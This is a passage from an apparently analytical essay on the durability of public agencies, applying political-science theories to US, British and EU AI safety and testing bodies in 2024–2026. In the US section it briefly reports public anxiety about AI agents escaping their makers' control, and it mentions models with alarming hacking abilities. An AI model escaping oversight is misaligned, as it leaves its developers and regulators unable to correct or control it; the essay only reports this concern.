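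Presidents can also weaken protections that a court would uphold by firing officials before it rules. A removal clause gives a fired official grounds to sue, but it can't keep the official at work, and the lawsuit may take longer than the job is worth. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 precedent, never returned to the trade commission. He died before the Court ruled in his favour, and his heirs received the back pay. The product safety commissioners waited sixteen months for their appeal, and the president had the commission he wanted for nearly all of that time.

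### Change without a decision

Some opponents don't need to act. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) define drift as a change in a policy's effects that happens when circumstances change and nobody updates its rules. One of their examples is a regulator that doesn't add inspectors as the activity they inspect grows. If an industry grows by 7 per cent a year and the number of inspectors stays the same, each inspector has about twice as much to cover after ten years, even though no one has voted to weaken the regulator.

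Inflation can have a similar effect on a budget. Congress authorised $55 million for the product safety commission's first year. That would be roughly $400 million at 2024 prices, well over twice the commission's 2024 appropriation. The comparison is rough because an authorisation is only a ceiling on what Congress may appropriate, and deliberate cuts explain part of the gap. But before adjusting for inflation, the 2024 figure is almost three times the 1972 one, so a member of Congress could truthfully say that funding had gone up.

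Drift exposes a weakness in Moe's argument that veto points protect an agency. The veto points that stop opponents from repealing the agency's statute also stop supporters from updating it. Once the law is out of date, supporters rather than opponents need the votes to change it. Galvin and Hacker argue that blocking an update is usually much easier than passing one, and harder for voters to notice. Campaigners have to persuade voters that things would have been better if Congress had passed a law that most of them never heard about.

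A detailed mandate is especially vulnerable to drift, because specific rules tend to go out of date sooner than general ones. A broad mandate lets a friendly regulator adapt to new conditions, but it also lets a hostile one use the same words for a different purpose, which political scientists call conversion. Founders can reduce drift with less risk of conversion by writing automatic adjustments into the law, such as penalties that rise with inflation. These adjustments work only for changes that founders can foresee and measure.

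People harmed by drift fight back. Galvin and Hacker trace American labour law, health care, welfare and disability insurance over several decades. When supporters of the original policies couldn't get them through Congress again, they turned to states, courts and administrators. New groups also formed to represent people whom the old policies no longer served, and these groups often disagreed with the original supporters about what to do.

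Such workarounds can cause enough trouble that even some beneficiaries of drift accept a new law. Congress eventually passed major reforms of health care and welfare, but not of labour law or disability insurance. Because Galvin and Hacker chose four large, well-documented cases in which they already knew drift had occurred, their evidence is better at showing how people respond to drift than how often it disables an agency. Drift can also expand a policy rather than shrink it, as it did with disability insurance.

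### What is removal protection worth now?

The product safety commission's statute stayed unchanged through 2025 and 2026, but the president and the courts took away its independence. Founders who might face the same attack should give up less in exchange for protection, as in the earlier extension of de Figueiredo's game. They should now give up almost nothing for removal protection at a new American regulator with enforcement powers, because courts will probably refuse to enforce that protection.

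The coalition of 1972 may still have made a good bargain. At the 5 per cent discount rate used earlier to value a promise, 52 years of protection is worth about 92 per cent as much as permanent protection. It is harder to tell whether the clause deterred any president in those years.

Losing the protection can also leave founders worse off than if they had never relied on it. When the U.S. Supreme Court finds a removal clause unconstitutional, it usually strikes out only that clause and leaves the agency's powers in place. In a separate opinion in the 2026 case, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. He answered "very possibly not", but accepted that Congress had also given broad powers to agencies whose heads never had removal protection.

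Congress could take those powers back, but a president would probably veto the bill, so supporters would need two-thirds of both chambers to override it. The veto points that made the agency hard to repeal would also make it hard to end the president's control. In the insurance formula, the worst outcome for a coalition was losing the value of its programme. A coalition that gives a regulator strong powers and then loses control of it may end up worse off than that, because its opponents can use those powers against it.

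Founders who still want protection have to rely more on features that don't restrict dismissal, such as narrower powers, independent income or duties that citizens can enforce in court. Quorum and supermajority rules are also still available, but they can stop an agency from acting, as the safety commission's months without a quorum show. This protects standards the agency has already issued, but is much less useful to founders whose agency has yet to write any.

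## What does the theory predict for AI safety bodies in the United States, and what has happened?

The main AI safety body in the United States is a small office in the Commerce Department. It opened in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The office tests advanced models, some of them before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that make them. It can't stop a release, and no statute sets out its duties.

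### What should happen to a body like this?

When the institute opened, Democrats held the presidency and a bare majority in the Senate, Republicans controlled the House, and the next presidential election was a year away. The founders had a roughly even chance of keeping power. Under the figures used earlier for de Figueiredo's insulation game, a coalition with those odds should give up as much as a third of its programme's value for reliable protection. Moe would expect it to ask for a detailed mandate and a place in government beyond a hostile president's reach.

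Those things were hard to get, because a statute had to pass the Republican House and, in practice, win 60 votes in the Senate. Under the insurance formula, the founders may also have had reason not to try at first. The premium would have included months of delay and whatever Republicans asked for in return, while *L*, the value that opponents could destroy, was small for an office that hadn't yet tested anything. Starting without protection therefore fits the theory. It would count against the theory if the founders had shown no interest in a statute once the institute had work worth protecting.

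A body that rests on executive action should be easy to redirect. Lewis found that agencies created by statute lasted about 1.6 times as long as others, but there are easier ways to change an office than closing it. A new administration can give it a different name, head and instructions without asking Congress, and then has little reason to close it, so the organisation should outlast its original purpose.

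Patashnik's work implies that the office's future depends on who comes to rely on it once public attention fades. Its benefits are spread thinly over the whole public, and companies can sell models without its approval. It is therefore likely to stay weak unless companies, auditors or other agencies come to need its tests.

In De Figueiredo's reciprocity game, a new president would leave the previous one's AI programme alone if β, the payoff from letting both parties' programmes stand, is high enough. This payoff is higher if voters in both parties want oversight of AI, because each party then gets something from the other's programme.

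A simpler explanation has little to do with elections. As models become more capable, governments may keep their testing bodies because they need people who understand the models. If so, the office's fortunes should depend mostly on how capable the models are, and its legal form should matter little.

### From safety institute to CAISSI

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, and the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute at his direction the next month, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards. When the department announced the institute's leaders, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the work would include writing guidelines for safety and security, engaging with civil society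 and business, and cooperating with allies. VentureBeat reported that senators from both parties had asked for $10 million for the institute in January 2024 but did not know whether they would get it.

Supporters then sought a statute. In 2024 the House science committee approved a bill to establish a centre for AI evaluation, as Tech Policy Press reported, but it never became law. The attempt fits the insurance argument only loosely, because Republicans ran the committee and, hoping to take over the executive branch, had little reason to protect the institute from a future Republican administration. Some of them may have supported the bill simply because they wanted AI systems evaluated.

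Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department could keep running it. A month later, people feared that staff cuts would severely weaken it. The defenders quoted in Fortune (2025) came from two advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Center for AI Policy.

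The institute survived the cuts, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped "safety" from its name. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The renamed centre was to evaluate and "enhance" American innovation and check that commercial systems met national security standards.

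The upheaval was greater in 2026, with the same president in office:

- **April.** The White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked.
- **May.** The centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Commerce Department later took details of the new agreements off its website without explanation.
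- **June.** Officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.
- **July.** Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director, as Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported.
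- **October.** The administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. An official there blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The centre's advice also carried little weight in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to block access to Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier and that Fall was briefed on it. But the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders.

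By November the centre still had no permanent director and had not resumed publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring it influence and money.

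### What has survived?

| What is meant | Position in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Third name, acting director, about $10 million a year from Congress | Alive but weak |
| The function | Model testing continues and covers more companies, but reports are no longer public | Mostly alive |
| The original purpose | National security and American leadership have largely displaced broader safety work | Much reduced |

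How well the function has fared depends on whom it was meant to inform. Testing to inform the government has expanded, but much of the work of informing everyone else stopped in June 2026.

The institute's work has also grown faster than its funding, which is the kind of drift that Galvin and Hacker describe. The senators asked for $10 million when the institute was new, and Congress now provides about that much each year. But the number of companies with testing agreements has risen from two to at least five, so the appropriation has fallen from $5 million per company to roughly $2 million. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. Even with that money, funding per company has fallen by 40%.

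The bills reflect the change of purpose. The 2024 bill aimed to keep the United States ahead in evaluating "the robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. A 2026 bill that would amend the same law has an almost identical title, but without those words. The change is smaller than the titles suggest, because the new bill still covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, which safety researchers also worry about, and Raimondo had mentioned security from the start.

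Lewis's findings predicted this pattern well. Congress didn't vote on either renaming, either change of director or the halt to publication. Under the insurance argument, however, most of the danger should come when power changes hands, and here the second year of a presidency was more disruptive than the first. Founders who think only about the next election will underestimate how often a single administration can change its policy.

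### What legal force do the 2026 measures have?

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for examining powerful models. The framework would let the government see a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities. The order does not name the centre, and it mentions NIST's director only as the person through whom agencies consult the commerce secretary.

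An earlier draft called for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land reports that Trump put off signing that version after the industry objected. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, was among those who objected.

The order binds federal agencies but gives no one a right to enforce it in court. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws untouched. Later in June the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to block a company's model, which gives rival companies good reason to accept a "voluntary" review.

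The White House finalised its framework for testing AI models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The companies that agreed to the framework know its terms. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the president, promising internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (webindia123, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it.

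The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the White House task force on AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the results of the meeting. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

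| Measure | What it rests on | What a company risks by refusing | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | The president's authority over agencies | Nothing under the order itself | Any president, with a new order |
| September accord and December deadlines | Signed or stated promises | Bad publicity and an angry White House | Any company, by ignoring them |
| Export controls | An existing statute | Legal penalties | The Commerce Department case by case, or Congress |

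A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim for deceiving customers. But the Federal Trade Commission, which brings many such cases, has answered to the president since the removal-power ruling. The accord's value therefore depends largely on the current president's interest in it.

### Would a statute protect the centre?

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would write the centre into law. If both chambers don't pass the bill before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to start again, as they did after 2024.

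Beyond establishing the centre in law, the bill would give it very little of the protection that winning coalitions seek in Moe's theory. As drafted, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has the Commerce Department appoint the director, with no fixed term and no protection from removal. It authorises $20 million a year, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules, and the whole section would expire after five years.

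If the bill became law at the start of 2027, it would last until early 2032, covering the first three years of the next president's term. Supporters would then have to find the votes to renew it, as supporters of the 1934 tariff law did.

The bill's most revealing clause lets the director publish evaluations "as the Director determines appropriate". We can apply the same test as we did to the 1972 product safety law. A duty to publish within, say, 90 days would seriously constrain a director who didn't want to inform the public, but would only slightly inconvenience one who did. The bill as drafted contains no such duty, so an administration could halt publication again the day after the law passed.

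Other clauses protect companies that share information with the centre. The centre could not release a company's information without consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These protections might persuade more companies to take part, but they would also prevent regulators from acting on a danger solely because a company had disclosed it to the centre.

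Some members wanted a stronger body. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed an amendment authorising $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Transformer explains that a procedural rule capped the figure at $20 million. The committee added work on standards for AI agents and on AI systems that carry out AI research. Its Republican chairman, Babin, said it was important to fund the centre adequately.

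A more ambitious proposal, the Great American AI Act, is a draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would make large developers hire licensed auditors and put the centre in charge of approving them, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also override certain state AI laws for three years, and Transformer says this clause has left the draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal testing role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

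Removal protection may be slightly less hopeless here than at a regulator. A testing office that only informed Congress might fall within the exception the Supreme Court left in 2026. An office that sits in the Commerce Department and advises the president's staff probably wouldn't, and the bill's drafters didn't try to include removal protection.

States have moved faster. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that New York and California have both passed laws on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. New York's, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, provides for an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Unlike the federal centre, this office is based on a statute, and the companies it oversees have legal duties. But it has little protection from the governor, who chooses the department's head. Congress is a bigger threat. A state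 statute can't insure the office against a federal law like the draft by Obernolte and Trahan, which could take away much of its work.

### Who would defend the centre?

AI companies are the centre's most powerful potential supporters. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give it more money and support, according to ABC News. The export controls may give companies more reason to support the centre, because a company facing a sudden ban would rather argue about test results than compete for the president's attention. Broadcasters valued a working regulator for a similar reason.

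So far, though, companies don't seem to rely on the centre much. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by Britain's equivalent body and none found by the American centre. The centre may have found some in secret, but its supporters can't cite those when defending its budget. Transformer favours a stronger centre, and the publication's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for AI safety research, but anyone can check the claim against the documents.

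Auditors could become a constituency for the centre if it licensed them, because they would lose business whenever a president left it without staff. The accord creates demand for auditors but does not make them depend on the centre. The companies choose and pay them, so auditors are likely to be loyal to the companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Testing companies may form closer ties with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks in October through a partnership with the centre.

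The security agencies could support the centre or replace it. They need people who can measure what a model can do, and Reuters reports that the centre has a role in the framework for testing models before release. But the June order gives the main judgement to the NSA, which can build its own team and keep its results classified. The NSA therefore has no particular reason to defend the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department.

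The remaining constituency is the public and the groups that speak for it. They have defended the centre since the scare of February 2025, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing. The halt in publishing hurts this constituency most, because hardly anyone outside government can now see what the centre does, and Patashnik's cases suggest that people defend benefits they can see.

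The centre's opponents mostly want it to have less influence, and few seem to want it closed. Sacks and others objected to a long review period. Transformer also reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pressed for terms friendlier to the industry. These opponents don't need a repeal bill to limit the centre's influence while its advice is optional.

### Have the parties reached a truce?

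The unanimous committee vote looks like a sign of support from both parties. So does the fact that Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office but kept the institute it had inspired. MeriTalk traces Obernolte's plan to make the centre permanent back to a bipartisan task force in the previous Congress. Critics on the left mostly want more oversight. California Insider quotes Senator Bernie Sanders saying that Trump's order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", and reports a similar reaction from California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom.

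But Trump did overturn the order itself, and about seventeen months later he revived part of the idea under his own name. If the two parties had been observing a truce, there would have been no such gap. The committee vote is also weaker evidence than it looks, because members had little reason to oppose a body with no regulatory power and an expiry date.

There is even less evidence about voters. ABC News reports growing public anxiety about AI agents that escape their makers' control, and this anxiety probably helped produce the September accord. But it could push a president to announce something without making anyone care whether a Commerce Department office publishes its reports. A real test will come only when a Democratic president inherits Trump's framework and accord, because so far only one side has had the chance to show restraint.

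### Or does the government just need the tests?

The timing favours this explanation over the political ones. The administration talked down safety in 2025, then signed new testing agreements in May 2026 and followed them with the review order and the export controls in June. No election fell between those dates, and fear of losing power can't explain why the same president changed position. But models such as Mythos had become good enough at hacking to alarm officials, and the order accordingly defines the models it covers by their cyber capabilities.

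Usefulness explains much less about the centre itself. A government would normally give an office it found indispensable a permanent head, a growing budget and a place in meetings where ministers or presidents make decisions. The centre got none of these. The government kept the testing but moved control of it to the NSA and the White House. On this evidence, usefulness protects a function but gives the organisation that performs it only a modest advantage over its rivals.

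The White House's interest in the tests may even work against their original purpose. A president can use a confidential warning about a model, but a published one may embarrass him or annoy a company he wants to please, so the White House has more reason to control who sees the tests as it comes to value them more. This would explain why testing expanded in May 2026 but publication stopped in June.

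Usefulness also overlaps with Patashnik's theory, since it makes the government one of the centre's clients. Separating usefulness from the legal argument would require comparing AI bodies that do similar work under different kinds of law. The federal centre and the June order can't provide that comparison because both rest on executive action. New York's office might provide it, if Congress leaves the office alone. The House bill would too, if it passed in time for the next president to inherit a centre that he or she could neglect but not abolish by order.

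## How durable are AI safety bodies in Britain and the European Union?

Britain's AI Security Institute, like its American counterpart, has no statutory basis. Even if Parliament passed a statute for it, the next majority could easily repeal it. The EU's AI Office enforces a law that can be changed only if three EU institutions agree.

### What can founders do when the next majority can repeal anything?

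In 1994, Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell compared American and British government and argued that once an American bargain becomes law, its survival is "virtually guaranteed". De Figueiredo quotes this line, but Lewis's closure figures show that it is an exaggeration. In Britain, the party with a majority in the House of Commons normally runs the government and passes the laws. The House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but can't stop them. The next government is therefore bound by a detailed mandate only until it passes its own bill.

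Founders of British agencies can protect them less than American founders can, but they also burden them with fewer rules. Altintas and Marin (2004), in *Design and Timing in Bureaucratic Reform in Presidential vs Parliamentary System*, summarise Moe and Caldwell's reasoning. A British majority doesn't have to bargain with a president or a hostile chamber over an agency's structure, so its agencies escape much of the red tape found in American ones. To make a policy last, the majority has to rely on informal methods, such as building a reputation and co-opting potential opponents.

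Front-loading an agency's benefits, one of the devices on Moe's American list, also works without legal barriers, because it gives people something to lose before the next government arrives. Patashnik's cases suggest that founders can also spread the benefits across groups that matter to more than one party, and help those groups organise. Founders can spread benefits too thinly, as Congress did with Model Cities, where each district's share was too small for anyone to defend.

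The other possibility is a truce of the kind de Figueiredo's reciprocity game predicts, in which evenly matched parties leave each other's programmes in place because each expects to be out of office about half the time.

### What happened to British agencies when governments changed?

Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, followed 723 British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. By their count, 420 (58 per cent) ended, at a median age of ten years. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a feature of a body multiplies its risk of ending in any given year. A multiple of 0.5 means half the risk, and 1 means no difference.

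| Comparison | Multiple of yearly risk | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators, against bodies that represent groups such as consumers | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.75 |
| Bodies that supply expertise, against the same group | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Executive bodies and non-ministerial departments, against advisory bodies | 0.54 | 0.42 to 0.70 |
| Government further from the founding government's politics | 1.00 | 0.89 to 1.12 |
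| Government further to the right | 1.19 | 1.06 to 1.32 |

The last two rows show the effect of a one-standard-deviation move on a left–right scale, and the last row assumes average government debt. The ranges come from the model's coefficients because the article calculates its own ranges for these multiples by adding and subtracting the coefficients' margins of error without converting them.

Executive bodies carry out work of their own, and non-ministerial departments, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, have a board or director-general in charge instead of a minister. If an advisory body that represents consumers has a 35 per cent chance of lasting ten years, then on these estimates an executive body with the same purpose would have a chance of about 56 per cent, and an executive regulator about 75 per cent.

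Lewis found that an American agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher under a president from a different party. Greasley and Hanretty expected a large effect in Britain too, because a new government there faces few veto points, but their estimate (fourth row) is almost exactly zero.

The paper offers three explanations. British governments may not design agencies to favour their own side. The parties may be restraining themselves because they expect retaliation, as in de Figueiredo's truce. Or agencies may adjust to each new government just enough to make abolition pointless. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. They also include only one change of governing party, Labour's victory in 1997, so the result depends heavily on how one Labour government treated the agencies it inherited from the Conservatives.

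If the third explanation is right, an agency that survives by adjusting may drop the purpose its founders wanted to protect. A government can also impose the changes itself. Labour created the Food Standards Agency in 2000, after a decade of food scares had destroyed much of the public's trust in the agriculture ministry. In 2010 the press reported that the new Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition was thinking of abolishing the agency. The coalition kept it but took away its work on food labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests, and on whether food was what sellers claimed. Horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, and the National Audit Office linked the scandal to the 2010 changes.

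That coalition also provides a second change of party to study. Its review of public bodies, which the press called the "bonfire of the quangos", covered 901 organisations, almost half of them founded by Labour since 1997. *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) used a logistic regression on 618 of them to test what predicted the government's decisions. Advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive than others, and age made a difference, but whether Labour had founded a body did not significantly affect its chances. This agrees with Greasley and Hanretty, but O'Leary measured ministers' proposals rather than eventual closures, and the model explains at most about a fifth of the variation. The Liberal Democrats had also shown less interest in cutting public bodies than their Conservative partners.

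The review shows that a British statute gives a public body only limited protection. Many of the bodies marked for closure had a statutory basis, so the coalition put its changes into a single bill. The bill was amended and long delayed, O'Leary reports, but it became law in 2011. Statutes therefore gave these bodies more time, and gave some of them a chance to lobby, but one Act was enough to deal with all of them. Advisory bodies were easier targets because they rarely had their own budgets. Closing a body may also change less than it seems to, since many of its employees are likely to stay in public service and do much the same job, according to the Institute for Government's *Abolishing public bodies* (2023).

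Executive agencies, which carry out government services under closer ministerial control, are a harsher test of durability. In *The Politics of Agency Death*, James, Petrovsky and colleagues applied survival models to the executive agencies that existed between 1989 and 2012. They found that ministers tended to end agencies that previous ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were not at greater risk, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat safer.

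In that study, 109 of 153 agencies (71 per cent) ended, compared with 58 per cent in Greasley and Hanretty's. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) point out in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* that the two rates are not directly comparable. Greasley and Hanretty count a change of name as a termination, because a new name discards the reputation attached to the old one. James and colleagues ignore name changes but count the end of an agency's governance structure, meaning its managers' defined roles and the people they answer to.

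Even so, the studies are consistent. The bodies closest to ministers suffered most when ministers wanted to make a mark, and this could happen even when a minister's predecessor came from the same party. Formal distance from ministers seems to have helped, which one would not expect from Moe and Caldwell's argument. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that a government loses credibility with investors and the public when it abolishes a regulator, even if no veto point stands in its way. But part of the benefit of distance probably comes from size, since executive bodies tend to be larger and more expensive to close than advisory ones. Greasley and Hanretty could not find reliable figures on staff or budgets to control for this.

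### An institute that both parties have kept

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up an AI taskforce with £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of an international summit at Bletchley Park. The Conservatives trailed Labour by roughly twenty points in the polls, and an election was due within about fourteen months. Sunak therefore had a strong reason to insulate the institute from the next government, yet he did not propose a statute. By Moe and Caldwell's argument, a British prime minister might not bother with one, since a Labour majority could have repealed it. But Sunak had said that he would not rush to regulate AI, so he may simply not have wanted the powers that a statute would normally bring.

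The institute is a research organisation inside a ministry, so ministers can change its remit, leaders or budget without passing a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it also has no legal power to make companies hand over their models and relies on their goodwill.

Labour won the July 2024 election with a very large majority and kept the institute. In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a new law would turn it into an arm's-length body and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. In February 2025 he renamed it the AI Security Institute instead. He told it to concentrate on serious security risks, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

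The change of name counts as a termination under Greasley and Hanretty's definition but not under James and colleagues'. The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests, because it had studied cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start. Party rivalry does not explain the timing, since Labour had already been in office for seven months and was promising to strengthen the institute. The announcement came in the same week that Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The government more likely wanted to stay close to the new American administration, which was hostile to the language of "safety", although ministers did not give this as a reason.

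In de Figueiredo's game, a truce means sparing something that you would rather destroy. Labour's decision to keep the institute doesn't fit that definition, because Labour wanted a testing body as much as Sunak had. The institute's staffing suggests a consensus between the parties. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, is now one of its two directors under a Labour prime minister, Andy Burnham.

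The institute is also in a strong position by other measures in December 2026. It has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks of their own technology. In September Jade Leung became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute's directors can write directly to the prime minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which Downing Street published a day after it was dated.

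The ministry around the institute looks less stable. The institute's website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but the government published a speech by Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. British prime ministers can reorganise ministries without a new Act, so an organisation inside one can get a new minister with different priorities at short notice. James and colleagues' results suggest that such a change deserves as much attention as the next election.

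Britain and the United States gave their institutes nearly the same legal form, founded them in the same month and renamed them in the same year. The American government then moved much of the influence over testing to other offices, while the British government promoted its institute's staff and added to its partners. Legal form can't explain that difference. Usefulness may explain part of it, if the British institute became good at its work sooner, but luck also mattered, because the Labour governments in power since 2024 have not treated the institute as a rival's project.

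### Who would defend the British institute?

Sunak's founding choices look much like the informal strategy that Moe and Caldwell describe. The institute started testing quickly and has produced visible results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with attracting technical talent for less than the private sector pays. Non-profit organisations use its testing tools, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. None of this guarantees survival, since James and colleagues found that good performance did not protect agencies. The institute's performance matters less than what other organisations would lose if it closed.

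The institute's most powerful users are inside the government. In October 2026 Narayan announced plans to strengthen the government's cyber defences with advanced AI, set up a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents, and consider changes to a cybersecurity bill. The Cabinet Office issued the accompanying press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), with the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre. Security officials are useful allies because no party wants voters to think it careless about cyberattacks. However, they have more reason to defend tests for hacking than research into other risks, so their support may protect the institute while narrowing its work.

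AI companies gain expert testing from the institute, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published weaknesses it found. Their support is conditional because they can withdraw access to their models whenever the tests become inconvenient. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute's way of working, which depends on seeing models before release, has already "been under threat". Losing that access would be a form of drift, since the institute could lose its function even if every minister still supported it and its staff and budget stayed the same.

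Dependence on the companies also puts the institute in an awkward political position. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. Because the institute needs companies' permission to test their products, it has good reason to avoid campaigning for rules they dislike.

### What would the promised statute add?

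By November 2026 the institute still had no legal power over companies, despite Kyle's promise. Greasley and Hanretty's estimates give a rough idea of how much its risk of closure would fall if Parliament made it an arm's-length body. If its present risk resembles an advisory body's, moving to the executive category would cut the yearly risk by about 46 per cent. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because some of that difference reflects size, and the institute is already much larger than a typical advisory body.

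A power to require testing would matter more than the change of status. Britain can't command a laboratory in California, but it could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. The institute would then have a legal power to rely on if companies stopped cooperating voluntarily. Companies might well fight such a power, since it would turn their partner into a regulator, and those that now praise the institute could organise against it. Putting the institute under an independent board, at a distance from ministers, might also reduce its access to Downing Street, which is one of its main advantages.

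The real test of the statute would be a government that wanted to repeal it. Greasley and Hanretty warn that their findings come from a period of long single-party governments and few close elections, which may not return. The truce explanation depends especially on those conditions. Labour and the Conservatives have each created agencies that they would like the other to spare, but a party that has never governed nationally, such as Reform UK, has none. It would have less to fear from retaliation, at least until it had created some agencies of its own. Nothing suggests that Reform UK plans to close the institute, but its promise to scrap the net zero target shows that a new party may give little weight to an established consensus.

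### A fragile office and a firmer law

Moe and Caldwell had single-party majorities in mind. Altintas and Marin argue that when several parties share power in a parliamentary system instead, reforms need many people's agreement to pass and so are also harder to undo. Their argument is theoretical and concerns south-eastern Europe, but it applies even more strongly to the European Union, where no single party or country has a majority.

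The European Commission, the EU's executive, founded the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024 and placed it inside one of its departments. Later that year the EU adopted the AI Act, which regulates AI across its 27 member states. The Act makes the Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and requires it to assign this work to the Office. As passed, the Act allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and, from August 2026, fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

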